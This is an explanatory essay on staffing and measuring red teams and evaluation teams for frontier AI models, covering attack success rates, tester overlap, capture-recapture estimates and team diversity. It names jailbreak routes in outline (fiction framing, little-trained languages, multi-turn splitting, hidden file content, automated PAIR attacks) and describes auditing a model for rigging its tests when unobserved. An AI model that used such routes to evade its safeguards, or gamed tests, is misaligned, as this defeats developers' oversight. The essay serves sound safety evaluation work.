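# How to Compose Red Teams and Evaluation Teams for Frontier AI Models

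## What these teams look for and how their findings are counted

Red teaming means assigning people to attack a plan, an organisation or a machine to find its weaknesses. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when a "red team" stood for the Soviet Union and a "blue team" for the United States, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, followed by the companies that build AI models.

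A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text and other data rather than specifying everything it will do, so they have to find out afterward what it can do and where it goes wrong. Companies, government institutes and outside groups assemble teams to test new models. Some teams consist of virologists or professional hackers, some of hundreds of crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online), and some largely of other AI models. Anyone who wants to know which mix of testers finds the most must first decide what counts as a finding.

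### Three kinds of test and the people who run them

A red team is a group of people or AI systems whose job is to make a model fail so that its developers can understand and fix the failures. In 2022, for example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, asked crowdworkers to chat with an assistant and get it to say harmful things. One suggestion was to ask it for help robbing a bank.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological attack, or carry out the harm itself. For example, testers might ask two groups of novices to plan a difficult piece of laboratory work, one group with the model and one with only a search engine, and have biologists score the plans. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a human uplift study. The testers don't need to trick the model, and may even use a version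 without safeguards, because they want to know what the model can do, even if it would normally refuse.

In an alignment audit, auditors investigate whether a model has aims or habits that its developers did not intend. For example, if a company has trained a model to write code that passes automatic tests, auditors might look at whether it has learned to rig the tests when there is no sign that anyone is checking. They could search its training data, read its internal reasoning and place it in situations where cheating would help it pass.

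The evaluation team is the whole group that designs, runs, grades and interprets such a test. A threat modeller works out who might cause harm and how, and therefore what is worth testing. Testers interact with the model. An elicitation engineer supplies the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out the model's full abilities; without that work, the test may underestimate what the model can do. A domain expert, such as a physician or a virologist, judges whether an answer would work in the real world. A grader, either a person or another AI model, decides whether each answer counts as a failure. One person often does several of these jobs.

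### Findings and failure modes

A finding is one reported instance of a failure. A failure mode is a kind of failure with a common cause or pattern. Many findings may belong to the same failure mode, so the team that reports the most findings may not have found the most failure modes.

Suppose two teams each make 100 attempts to get a model to help with something it should refuse. Team A succeeds 60 times, always by presenting the request as part of a work of fiction, such as a novel, a film script or a game scene. Team B succeeds 12 times, sometimes by asking in a language that the model's safety training barely covered, sometimes by spreading the request over several harmless-looking messages, and sometimes by hiding it in an uploaded file. Team A's attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a failure, is five times as high as Team B's, even though Team B has shown the developer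 three weaknesses and Team A only one.

That total depends on what counts as a separate failure mode. If novels, scripts and games count separately, the teams tie at three each. The result changes again if findings are also divided by subject. If Team A's successes cover weapons, fraud and drugs in every kind of fiction, while Team B's cover only five pairings of method and subject, the same attempts now put Team A ahead by nine to five.

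| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Findings | 60 | 12 |
| Attack success rate | 60% | 12% |
| Failure modes, by method | 1 | 3 |
| Failure modes, with each kind of fiction separate | 3 | 3 |
| Failure modes, with subjects separate as well | 9 | 5 |

One practical way to divide findings into failure modes is to group those that a single repair would stop. This rule is imperfect because nobody knows which findings a repair will stop until someone tries it. When comparing teams, it probably matters more to set the categories before seeing the results and to have the findings sorted by someone who does not know which team produced them.

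The categories also depend on who draws them up. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse collections of attacks for testing language models. They argue that practitioners construct harmfulness through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics, rather than simply discover it. In the interviews, practitioners' disciplines shaped whether they saw red teaming as open exploration or as classification. A team's make-up can therefore affect how it measures harm as well as what it finds.

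A developer wants both a sound count of the failure modes a team has found and an estimate of coverage, the share of the model's failure modes that the team has found at least once. Coverage depends partly on how many failure modes nobody has found, which statisticians can only estimate.

### What an attack success rate measures

Attack success rates are easy to compute, and many studies use them to rank models and methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two rates is meaningful only if they estimate comparable quantities and the procedure measures those quantities accurately.

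Their main example concerns jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safety training. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one, both against a version of Meta's Llama 2. For the older method they drew one answer to each harmful request. For their own they drew 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and counted the request as a success if the most promising answer passed. With that many tries, even a poor method looks good. If a request succeeds with probability p on one try, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is

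1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a small Llama 2 model 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader. Their paper is about models and attack methods, but the same arithmetic applies to teams. A team with more tries at each target will report a higher success rate, whoever its members are.

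Errors in grading distort the rate too. Let α be the true rate of failure, TPR the share of real failures that the grader catches, and FPR the share of acceptable answers that the grader wrongly marks as failures. The reported rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A grader can be right 80% of the time on each of two models that both fail half the time, and still report different failure rates for them. If it catches 90% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable answers, it reports a failure rate of 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable answers, it reports 46%. Grader errors could also distort a comparison between two teams attacking the same model if, for example, one team's methods produce garbled answers that the grader mistakes for compliance.

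Requests that don't clearly violate policy also inflate the rate. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, yet one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

They exempt red teaming that aims only to show that a failure exists. This seems right, because a developer can use one reproducible example of a new failure mode however many attempts it took. For anyone choosing a team, the success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the team has discovered, though it is a reasonable measure of how easily a known attack works.

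### How organisations staff these exercises

In a 2024 critique, Feffer and colleagues examined six early exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and a range of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. The organisers had used handpicked experts, crowds, or language models that attacked other language models. Crowds had limited time and only ordinary access to the models. Experts had fewer limits on time and computing power, and some of them used versions without safeguards. The crowds tended to stay with risks where they succeeded easily, so harder ones may have gone untested. Experts explored their chosen risks in more detail, but we can't tell from these six cases how much of that came from expertise and how much from the extra time.

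Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating loosely defined red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". They proposed questions for organisers to answer, including how they chose the team's members, how many came from outside, what expertise the members had and what blind spots the team might have.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reviews a much larger set of 228 works. Of these, 190 describe automated attacks and 38 describe manual exercises. An appendix sorts some of the manual exercises by how the organisers ran them.

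| Feature | Number of exercises | Total sorted, of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers involved | 15 with fewer than 100; 3 with 100 to 999; 1 with 1,000 or more | 19 |
| Way of working | 14 individual; 5 in teams | 19 |
| Expertise | 9 with domain experts; 4 with red-teaming specialists; 2 with crowdworkers; 1 with the general public (one exercise appears under both kinds of expert) | 15 |
| Incentive | 12 with money; 2 without | 14 |
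| Duration | 2 under an hour; 4 of hours to days; 3 of weeks | 9 |

The typical exercise in this list is small and has people working alone, but the list doesn't show whether working alone is a good idea. The counts are rough, and the size given for at least one exercise, a public prompt-hacking competition, is probably too low. Sessions lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks, and pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by security professionals.

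The appendix does not explain why so many exercises are missing from each row, so the gaps do not prove that the original reports left the information out. Feffer and colleagues did find that some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions, and that some researchers withhold instructions to prevent misuse. The 2024 critique found that organisers usually disclosed the costs of crowds but not those of expert teams. Few reports describe the demographics of the people who graded the answers.

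### What instructions alone can change

In the November 2026 paper, Feffer and colleagues also tested the effect of instructions. They started with five texts that organisers had written for human testers in exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 instruction sets. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and instructions for making the poison ricin.

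The same AI attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with PAIR, an automatic method that rewrites an attack based on the target's response. Five target models with downloadable weights faced all of these attacks, 22,500 in total, and 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

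Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% at the middle level and 17.3% when they named a specific harm. The rise from the middle level to the most specific came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds, success fell with each step towards more specific instructions. Medium-length instructions succeeded less often (14.9%) than short ones (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). Instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those that did not. In the study's statistical model, a typical change of target model shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm shifted them by about 1.24.

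Some of these results have stronger support than others. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, so the evidence on those is experimental, but length, examples and definitions came with the original texts. Only two of the five texts contained examples and only two contained definitions, so each comparison is between two texts and three others that also differ in many other ways. In a check where a stronger frontier model did the rewriting and attacking, the effects of examples and definitions were significant in the main test only if the analysis ignored other differences between the texts. In another check, where a frontier model was the only target, length had no significant effect. The effect of detail held in both checks.

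All the attackers were AI systems, and the main experiment used only one. Success rates rose when the frontier model replaced it, but that model had also rewritten the instructions, so the gain may not come from the attacker alone. The experiment therefore offers little guidance on which people to put in a team. It also measured success rates rather than counting failure modes. But the same attacker's success rate did rise or fall by several percentage points when its instructions changed.

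### When a difference belongs to the team

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that a red team's composition and instructions "can significantly influence the outcomes", including which risks the exercise covers. It cites a single study for the effects of both composition and instructions. The 2025 report contains nearly the same sentence.

In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people attacked a language model in 8,360 conversations. Of the study's 313 participants, 286 did at least one grading task, so at least 198 both attacked and graded. Each attacker received a randomly generated brief that could specify the rule to break, how hard to push, and the demographic group to target. Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks on it and outsiders made the other half. Their success rates did not differ significantly.

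Graders from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other graders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be chance. Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their conversations with those from Anthropic's and DEF CON's exercises, and concluded that structured briefs direct testers without narrowing coverage. They acknowledge that this comparison used existing datasets, with no controlled variation. The study behind the report's sentence is therefore decent evidence that the choice of graders matters, but it offers little evidence on whether different attackers would find different failure modes.

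Stronger evidence would need a comparison in which little but the people changes. Suppose a company's virologists report eight failure modes and its crowdworkers three. The company cannot yet credit virology, because any of the following could produce the same gap:

- Instructions direct the search. A brief that names biological risks will turn up more of them than a brief that asks for anything offensive.
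- Time decides which failures are worth pursuing. A tester with half an hour has good reason to repeat an easy attack, and one with two weeks can try something that may not work.
- Pay has a similar effect. A prize for every success rewards repetition. Weidinger and colleagues paid for time spent, so that nobody had a reason to rush.
- Access changes what a tester can see. Someone with an unprotected version of the model can examine its dangerous knowledge directly, while someone with the public version must first get past the safeguards.

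The number of testers, the attempts allowed per tester, their tools, the model version and the graders need the same treatment. A fair test would also use several teams of each kind, because a single pair of teams can differ by chance.

Some of these conditions are hard to separate from the people. A company may trust only its own staff or vetted experts with a model without safeguards, and virologists may not work for a crowdworker's wage. Comparing two teams together with their conditions can still help an organiser choose between them, but it won't show how much of the difference came from the people.

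## How overlap between testers limits what a team finds

Two testers who each find ten failure modes may have found anywhere from ten to twenty between them. The more often they find and miss the same ones, the less the second tester adds. Fairly simple probability shows how much this overlap reduces what a team finds, when a weaker tester adds more than another strong one, and how to estimate what the team has missed. Most of the evidence comes from software testing and usability research, so it applies to AI red teams only by analogy.

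### Pooling separate searches

Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that tester i finds failure mode j in the time allowed. That tester misses the mode with probability 1 − pᵢⱼ. If the testers work separately, the probability that all of them miss it is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. The number of failure modes that the team can expect to find at least once is therefore

Σⱼ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)]

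Here Π multiplies over testers and Σ adds over failure modes. Dividing the result by the total number of modes gives the team's expected coverage. A developer who cares more about some modes than others can give each one a weight.

In the simplest case every pᵢⱼ has the same value, λ. All n testers then miss a given mode with probability (1 − λ)^n, and if the model has N failure modes, the team can expect to find

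N(1 − (1 − λ)^n)

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted this curve to 11 studies of software interfaces. In some studies, researchers watched people use the software, and in others, evaluators inspected it. The fitted λ was 0.12 for a large office suite and 0.58 for a banking service inspected by people with two relevant kinds of expertise. The average was 0.31. At that value, one tester finds 31% of the problems, two find 52% and five find 84%, which is the source of the popular advice to test with five users. At 0.12, five testers find only 47%. *How Many Users Does it Take to Change a Web Site?* (2001), by the consultancy Syntagm, cites a study in which 18 users found less than half of a website's predicted problems.

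Real failure modes also differ in how hard they are to find, which reduces the share a team finds. Suppose each tester has a 0.5 probability of finding each mode in one half and a 0.1 probability for each mode in the other half. A single tester finds 30% of the modes on average, the same as if every mode had a probability of 0.3. But five testers find 69% instead of 83%, and reaching 95% takes 22 testers instead of nine, because the extra testers mostly find the easy modes again. Unequal difficulty always has this effect on teams of two or more, because the probability that all n testers miss a mode, (1 − p)^n, is convex in p, so its average over unequal modes is higher than its value at the average p.

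Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems were easier to find than others, but argued that a single λ would still work because independent Poisson processes (streams of random events) add up to another Poisson process. That is true of the total number of reports, but the number of different problems reported follows a sum of curves with different rates, which flattens sooner than a curve with a single rate. Their curve fitted the data closely for up to 15 people but tended to underestimate the total number of problems. Of the 145 problems found in the office suite, 76 had troubled only one of the 15 users, so there were probably many more still to find.

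It is an open question whether the failure modes of language models follow any such curve. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that within one field of use, the number of known failure modes grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures observed. At that limit, going from 100 failures to 1,000 would reveal as many new modes as going from 1,000 to 10,000. But the paper acknowledges that the necessary test is missing. It would require counting the modes in samples of different sizes from the same set of failures.

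### Why separate testers miss the same modes

Two people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. Engineers working on safety-critical software once had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that one version could make up for another's errors. In experiments, however, the versions tended to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee suggested in 1985 that this happens because some inputs are hard for everybody. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods and so may find different inputs hard.

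Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to different ways of finding faults in a single program, which is closer to red teaming. Let a(j) and b(j) be the probabilities that testers A and B miss failure mode j. For a mode chosen at random,

P(both miss it) = average of a × average of b + Cov(a, b)

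The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the modes that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if A's hard modes tend to be easy for B. For two testers of the same kind, or two runs of one AI attacker, a and b are identical, so the covariance is a variance, which is never negative. Two searches of the same kind therefore do worse together than they would if their results were independent, unless every mode is equally hard. Testers of different kinds can do better than that, because their covariance can be negative.

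Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an earlier experiment in which computer science students looked for eight faults planted in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. The analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who ran tests on it. One fault was missed by 15% of the code readers and 94% of the test runners. For another, the figures were 78% and 28%.

| Who searches | Share of faults missed |
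|---|---|
| One code reader | 42.6% |
| One test runner | 48.3% |
| Two code readers | 24.4% |
| Two test runners | 30.6% |
| One of each | 18.9% |

If the two methods had missed faults independently, the mixed pair would have missed 20.6%. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the figures for pairs from individual results, so they show how much the searches complemented each other, not how well two people would work together. Negative covariance helps, but a mixed team can be worth having without it. In one of the two programs, a mixed pair did best even though the covariance was slightly positive (+0.004).

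They also proved that if two testers of kind A would do exactly as well as two of kind B, one of each does better than either pair, provided the two kinds differ at all in what they miss. With more than two kinds, and similar conditions on their combinations, the best team divides its places among the kinds as evenly as possible. Real candidates are seldom so closely matched, but an organiser could make them so by giving the weaker kind more time.

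The best mix also depends on the faults. Four of the 16 planted faults involved the labelling of train routes, and the code readers were particularly bad at finding these. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that if half of a program's faults were of this type, two test runners would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, even though the covariance is negative. The test runners' advantage may not be real, because the calculation treats all faults within a type as equally hard, which favours matched pairs. But the team that suits one AI model may be wrong for the next if the two models have different weaknesses.

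### When a weaker tester is the better choice

In a small example of the trade-off between ability and overlap, an AI model has ten failure modes. A type A tester finds each of modes 1 to 6 with probability 0.5 and never finds the others. A type B tester finds each of modes 5 to 10 with probability 0.3 and never finds modes 1 to 4. Working alone, a type A tester finds an average of 3.0 modes and a type B tester finds 1.8. An organiser who ranked candidates by their individual results would hire only type A testers.

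| Team | Modes 1–4 | Modes 5–6 | Modes 7–10 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| AA | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 4.50 |
| AB | 2.00 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 4.50 |
| AAA | 3.50 | 1.75 | 0 | 5.25 |
| ABB | 2.00 | 1.51 | 2.04 | 5.55 |
| AAB | 3.00 | 1.65 | 1.20 | 5.85 |

The weaker tester, B, is as good a choice as another A for the second place on the team and a better choice for the third. If the team has one A tester, adding either a second A or a B adds 1.5 modes. If it has two A testers, a third A adds only 0.75 modes, while a B adds 1.35. A team of only A testers can't expect to find more than six modes, however large it is.

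The covariance formula shows why the two pairs tie. A misses a random mode with probability 0.70, and B with probability 0.82. The misses of two A testers have a covariance of 0.06, so both miss the mode with probability 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.55. For an A and a B the covariance is −0.024, so both miss it with probability 0.70 × 0.82 − 0.024 = 0.55. B's lower overlap with A exactly offsets its lower ability.

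This result depends on the numbers chosen. If B found modes with probability 0.25 instead of 0.3, the second place on the team would go to another A (4.5 modes against 4.25), though B would still win the third. If B kept the 0.3 probability but searched modes 1 to 6, as A does, B would never win a place. A weak tester is worth adding only if they can find things the others tend to miss. This claim is narrower than Hong and Page's result about varied problem-solvers beating the best individuals, because the testers here never build on one another's ideas.

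### Choosing testers by what they add

Given an existing team, a new tester x increases the expected number of modes found by

Σⱼ pₓⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

where the product runs over the current members. For each mode, this is the probability that x finds it and nobody else does. Every further member multiplies each term by another factor of at most 1, so x's contribution can only shrink or stay the same as the team grows. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. It is the precise form of diminishing returns.

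A simple way to build a team is the greedy rule, which starts with the tester who finds the most failure modes and then keeps adding whoever finds the most new ones. The rule does not always produce the best team. Suppose tester X always finds modes 1, 2, 3 and 4, Y always finds 1, 2 and 5, and Z always finds 3, 4 and 6. For a team of two, the greedy rule picks X and then either Y or Z, which finds five modes, while Y and Z together would find all six.

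Even so, the greedy team will find at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best team of the same size from the same candidates would find. To see why, suppose the best team has k members. At any stage, adding all k of them to the current team would close the whole gap between the current team's total and the best total. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap if added alone, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After k such steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best total, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. The 63% figure is a worst case, but in the example with X, Y and Z, the greedy team finds 83% of what the best team would.

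A comparison of security tools provides a real example, although it tested them on web applications rather than AI models. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran automated tools on 20 applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. Snyk Code, which scans code using fixed rules, found the most, 89. An AI reviewer, Claude Code running the model Opus 5, found 85, including 12 that Snyk Code had missed, bringing the total to 101. None of the other five tools scored in the same way added to that total, even though one had found 80 alone. Without Snyk Code, the best pair found only 89.

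If Snyk Code and the AI reviewer had missed vulnerabilities independently, they would have had about four misses in common. They had seven, so some vulnerabilities were probably hard for both. All the researchers work for Snyk, which sells Snyk Code. With different instructions, the same AI model did better than Snyk Code on a slightly smaller set, though each still found vulnerabilities that the other missed. "Nothing new" applies only to the 108 listed vulnerabilities. The AI tools found at least seven real vulnerabilities that were not on the list and that Snyk Code had missed.

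To follow the greedy rule, an organiser has to know which failure modes each candidate finds, including those that others have already reported. Red teams seldom record this. A bug list that merges duplicates loses the information, as does a scoreboard that gives only each person's number of successes. A bounty for the first report of each flaw discourages people from submitting duplicates. To collect the information, an organiser could have candidates attack the same older model separately and record every finding against a common list of failure modes.

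### Estimating what nobody has found

A team that keeps duplicate findings in its log can also estimate how many failure modes it has not found, using methods that ecologists and statisticians developed for counting animals and species.

Suppose six testers, working separately, log 40 findings that belong to 18 failure modes. Eight modes appear once in the log, four appear twice, and six appear four times.

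The oldest method, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, comes from catching animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. To use it here, split the testers into two groups of three. One group found 14 modes, the other found 12, and eight were common to both. The second group thus found 8/14 of what the first had found. If it also found 8/14 of all the modes there are, the total is

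14 × 12 / 8 = 21

and three remain unfound. Nielsen and Landauer's method for estimating the total from two evaluators gives the same answer when both find equally many problems.

Another estimate, Chao1, uses the rare modes in the log. If many modes have turned up only once and few have turned up twice, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. With S modes found so far, f₁ of them seen once and f₂ seen twice, the estimated total, as given by Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, is

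S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 18 + 64/8 = 26

which leaves eight unfound. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies such methods to machine-learning systems in use, describes Chao's formula as a lower bound.

The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next finding will belong to a new failure mode. The estimate is the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the number of findings, f₁/n, or 8/40 = 20%. This probability can be low even if many failure modes remain undiscovered, as long as each is rare.

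The estimates can also help a team decide whether to continue. Böhme gives a formula that combines them to predict what further testing will find. Here, another 40 findings would be expected to reveal about five new modes and lower the Good–Turing estimate to about 7%.

These numbers are all imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the Good–Turing estimate from n findings is within 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n) of the true value. At 95% confidence, that margin is 83 percentage points for 40 findings, which is too wide to be useful, and five points for 10,000. Typical errors are smaller than this worst-case bound, but a red team with a few dozen findings should still treat an estimate of 20% as a rough indication.

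### How similar testers distort the estimate

All three estimates become too optimistic if the testers resemble one another. In the example with ten failure modes, two A testers each find three modes on average, with 1.5 in common. The Lincoln–Petersen formula then gives an estimated total of 3 × 3 / 1.5 = 6, which is exactly the number of modes that A testers can find. The other four do not appear in the log, and the large overlap makes the search look nearly complete.

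An A tester and a B tester have the opposite problem. They can expect to find 3.0 and 1.8 modes with only 0.3 in common, which gives an estimate of 18. If q_A and q_B are the average probabilities of finding a mode, the estimate based on expected counts is

N × q_A q_B / (q_A q_B + Cov)

with the same covariance as before. Positive covariance makes it too low and negative covariance makes it too high. A varied team will therefore tend to find more and also be less likely to stop too early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team's failure to identify risks does not imply that they are low. The same is true of a low estimate from a team of similar people.

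Software engineers have tested these methods, which they call capture–recapture, on inspections in which several people read a document and list its defects. They often used documents with a known number of defects to check the estimates. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also reported underestimates, which they attributed to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. They proposed a correction based on past experience.

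Some capture-recapture models allow for some defects being harder to find than others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) recommended one of these models with an estimator called the jackknife. The jackknife leaves out each inspector in turn, counts the defects that drop off the list, and uses those counts to estimate how many more an extra inspector might have found. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) reported that most evaluations made the same recommendation, but that experience from practical use was still needed.

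The inspection results suggest that red teams should use at least four testers, and probably more, before relying on any estimate. Nielsen and Landauer's results are similar, with the standard deviation of their estimates of the total falling from 21% of the observed number with four people to 9% with six. But no estimator can correct for a failure mode that nobody on the team can find.

### Deciding when to stop

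Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the Good–Turing ratio to software releases in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They divide the number of defects that people testing an early version reported exactly once by the total number of reports. They call the result a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user will encounter a defect unseen in testing. The ratio tends to be too high because it counts every defect reported once as a sign of unseen defects, although some are ordinary defects that happened to be reported only once.

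The bound holds on average but can fail in a single case. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects, the ratio after 25 reports averaged 0.293 and the true probability averaged 0.277, but the ratio was at or above the true probability in only 53% of samples. With 100 reports, this rose to 89%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas used only simulated data, and they recommend adding a margin for sampling error. Without that margin, the ratio is better read as a slightly cautious estimate than as a bound.

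Developers also tend to check the estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks good, which makes them more likely to stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks. The method can be pictured as a gambler betting that the probability of a new kind of failure has fallen below some threshold, such as 10%. The gambler wins a little when a test session reveals no new kind of failure and loses when it reveals one. As long as the true probability is above the threshold, the odds are against the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. If the stake does grow that much, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence that the probability is below the threshold.

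Li and colleagues tried this on recorded sessions in which AI coding agents worked for real users. A language model identified the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 categories. The bound held throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of 1,000 simulated runs. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than 10% of future sessions would show a new kind of failure. A version that relied on cheap automatic labels needed ground-truth labels for only 896 sessions but took 8,943 sessions in total. Few teams of human testers could produce that many, and 10% is still a high rate. The bound also doesn't account for how serious a failure is, so it offers little reassurance about a rare catastrophic one.

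### Attackers who learn as they go

These methods assume that every finding is a random draw from the same source. That is roughly true of users who occasionally run into a defect during normal use, but not of attackers, who learn from what has worked.

An attacker who has found a good trick may repeat it. If one of the six testers in the example adds 40 more findings of a mode already well represented in the log, the Good–Turing estimate drops from 20% to 10%, although nobody has learned anything new. Attackers may also avoid what they already know. If the six testers had shared a list and reported each of the 18 modes only once, the Good–Turing estimate would be 100% (18/18), and a variant of Chao1 for logs without any mode seen twice would estimate 171 modes in total. Repairs during the exercise are a further problem because they change the set of failure modes while the testers are still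 sampling from it.

Some evidence suggests that adaptive searching need not ruin the estimates. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated software testing as the discovery of species, where each test input is like a captured insect and the program behaviour it triggers is the species. He ran a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. This fuzzer favours inputs similar to those that have already triggered new behaviour. Even so, the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as testing went on. How far this applies to a red team is doubtful, because a red team makes far fewer attempts and its members can change their whole approach from one attempt to the next.

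Even a good estimate applies only to the people or programs that did the sampling. A log from a fuzzer or a red team can be used to estimate how likely that same fuzzer or team is to find something new, but not how likely an ordinary user or a determined criminal is to run into a new failure. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between test tasks and real use, but only if the developer knows how much more or less likely each task was in testing than in real use, and nobody knows this for a prompt that an attacker has just invented.

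A red team could partly avoid the problem by reserving some time for a more regimented search. Testers would work alone on randomly assigned tasks against a fixed version of the model and log everything they found, including repeats. The team would base its estimates only on this part of the exercise. In the remaining time, testers could adapt, share tricks and pursue whatever looked promising.

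## When varied problem-solvers beat the best individuals

Testers who share tricks can build on each other's work, which the formulas for separate searches leave out. Hong and Page (2004) presented the best-known model of this kind of collaboration in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem. All the applicants are capable, scoring between 60% and 90%. The organisation could hire 20 of the top scorers or 20 applicants at random, and Hong and Page set out conditions under which the random 20 do better. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". People have cited the result in support of many diversity policies, including in a brief to the US Supreme Court. It has also drawn heavy criticism, much of it valid.

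### A search around a ring

The problem in Hong and Page's simulation is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Problem-solvers try to reach a point with a high value, but they can look at only a few points at a time. Each searches with a heuristic, or rule of thumb, made up of three different clockwise jumps of 1 to 12 steps. Someone with the heuristic (1, 4, 11) who stands at point 194 first looks at point 195 and moves there if its value is higher. From wherever she is now, she tries a jump of 4, then one of 11, then 1 again. She stops when none of her three jumps leads to a higher value. Because the order of the jumps matters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible problem-solvers.

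An individual's score is the average value of the points where she stops, taken over all n starting points:

(1/n) Σᵢ V(φ(i))

Here φ(i) is the point where a solver with heuristic φ stops after starting at point i, and V is its value.

Group members take turns searching. Each member searches until she is stuck, and the next starts from that point. After the last member's turn, the first tries again. The group stops when nobody can improve on the current point, and its score is again the average over all starting points. Hong and Page compared groups of the highest-scoring individuals with groups drawn at random, averaging the results over 50 trials.

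| Group size | Longest jump | Best individuals | Random individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation with groups of nine. The group of best individuals averaged 92.53 and the random group 94.82, with the random group scoring higher on 97.6% of 1,000 rings. The result is therefore solid, although the gap is only about two points.

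The random group wins because its members have fewer jumps in common. A lone solver gets stuck at any point higher than the three points her jumps can reach, but a group gets stuck only where every member is stuck. On one of the rings Grim and colleagues examined, the nine best solvers all used the jumps 4 and 12 and had only five different jumps between them. Nine random solvers have about 11 of the 12 possible jumps between them on average, so they stop only at points higher than about 11 others. Random solvers are also almost as good individually. In one of Hong and Page's runs, the ten best individuals averaged 87.1 when working alone, and the ten random ones averaged 85.6.

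### The theorem and its clones

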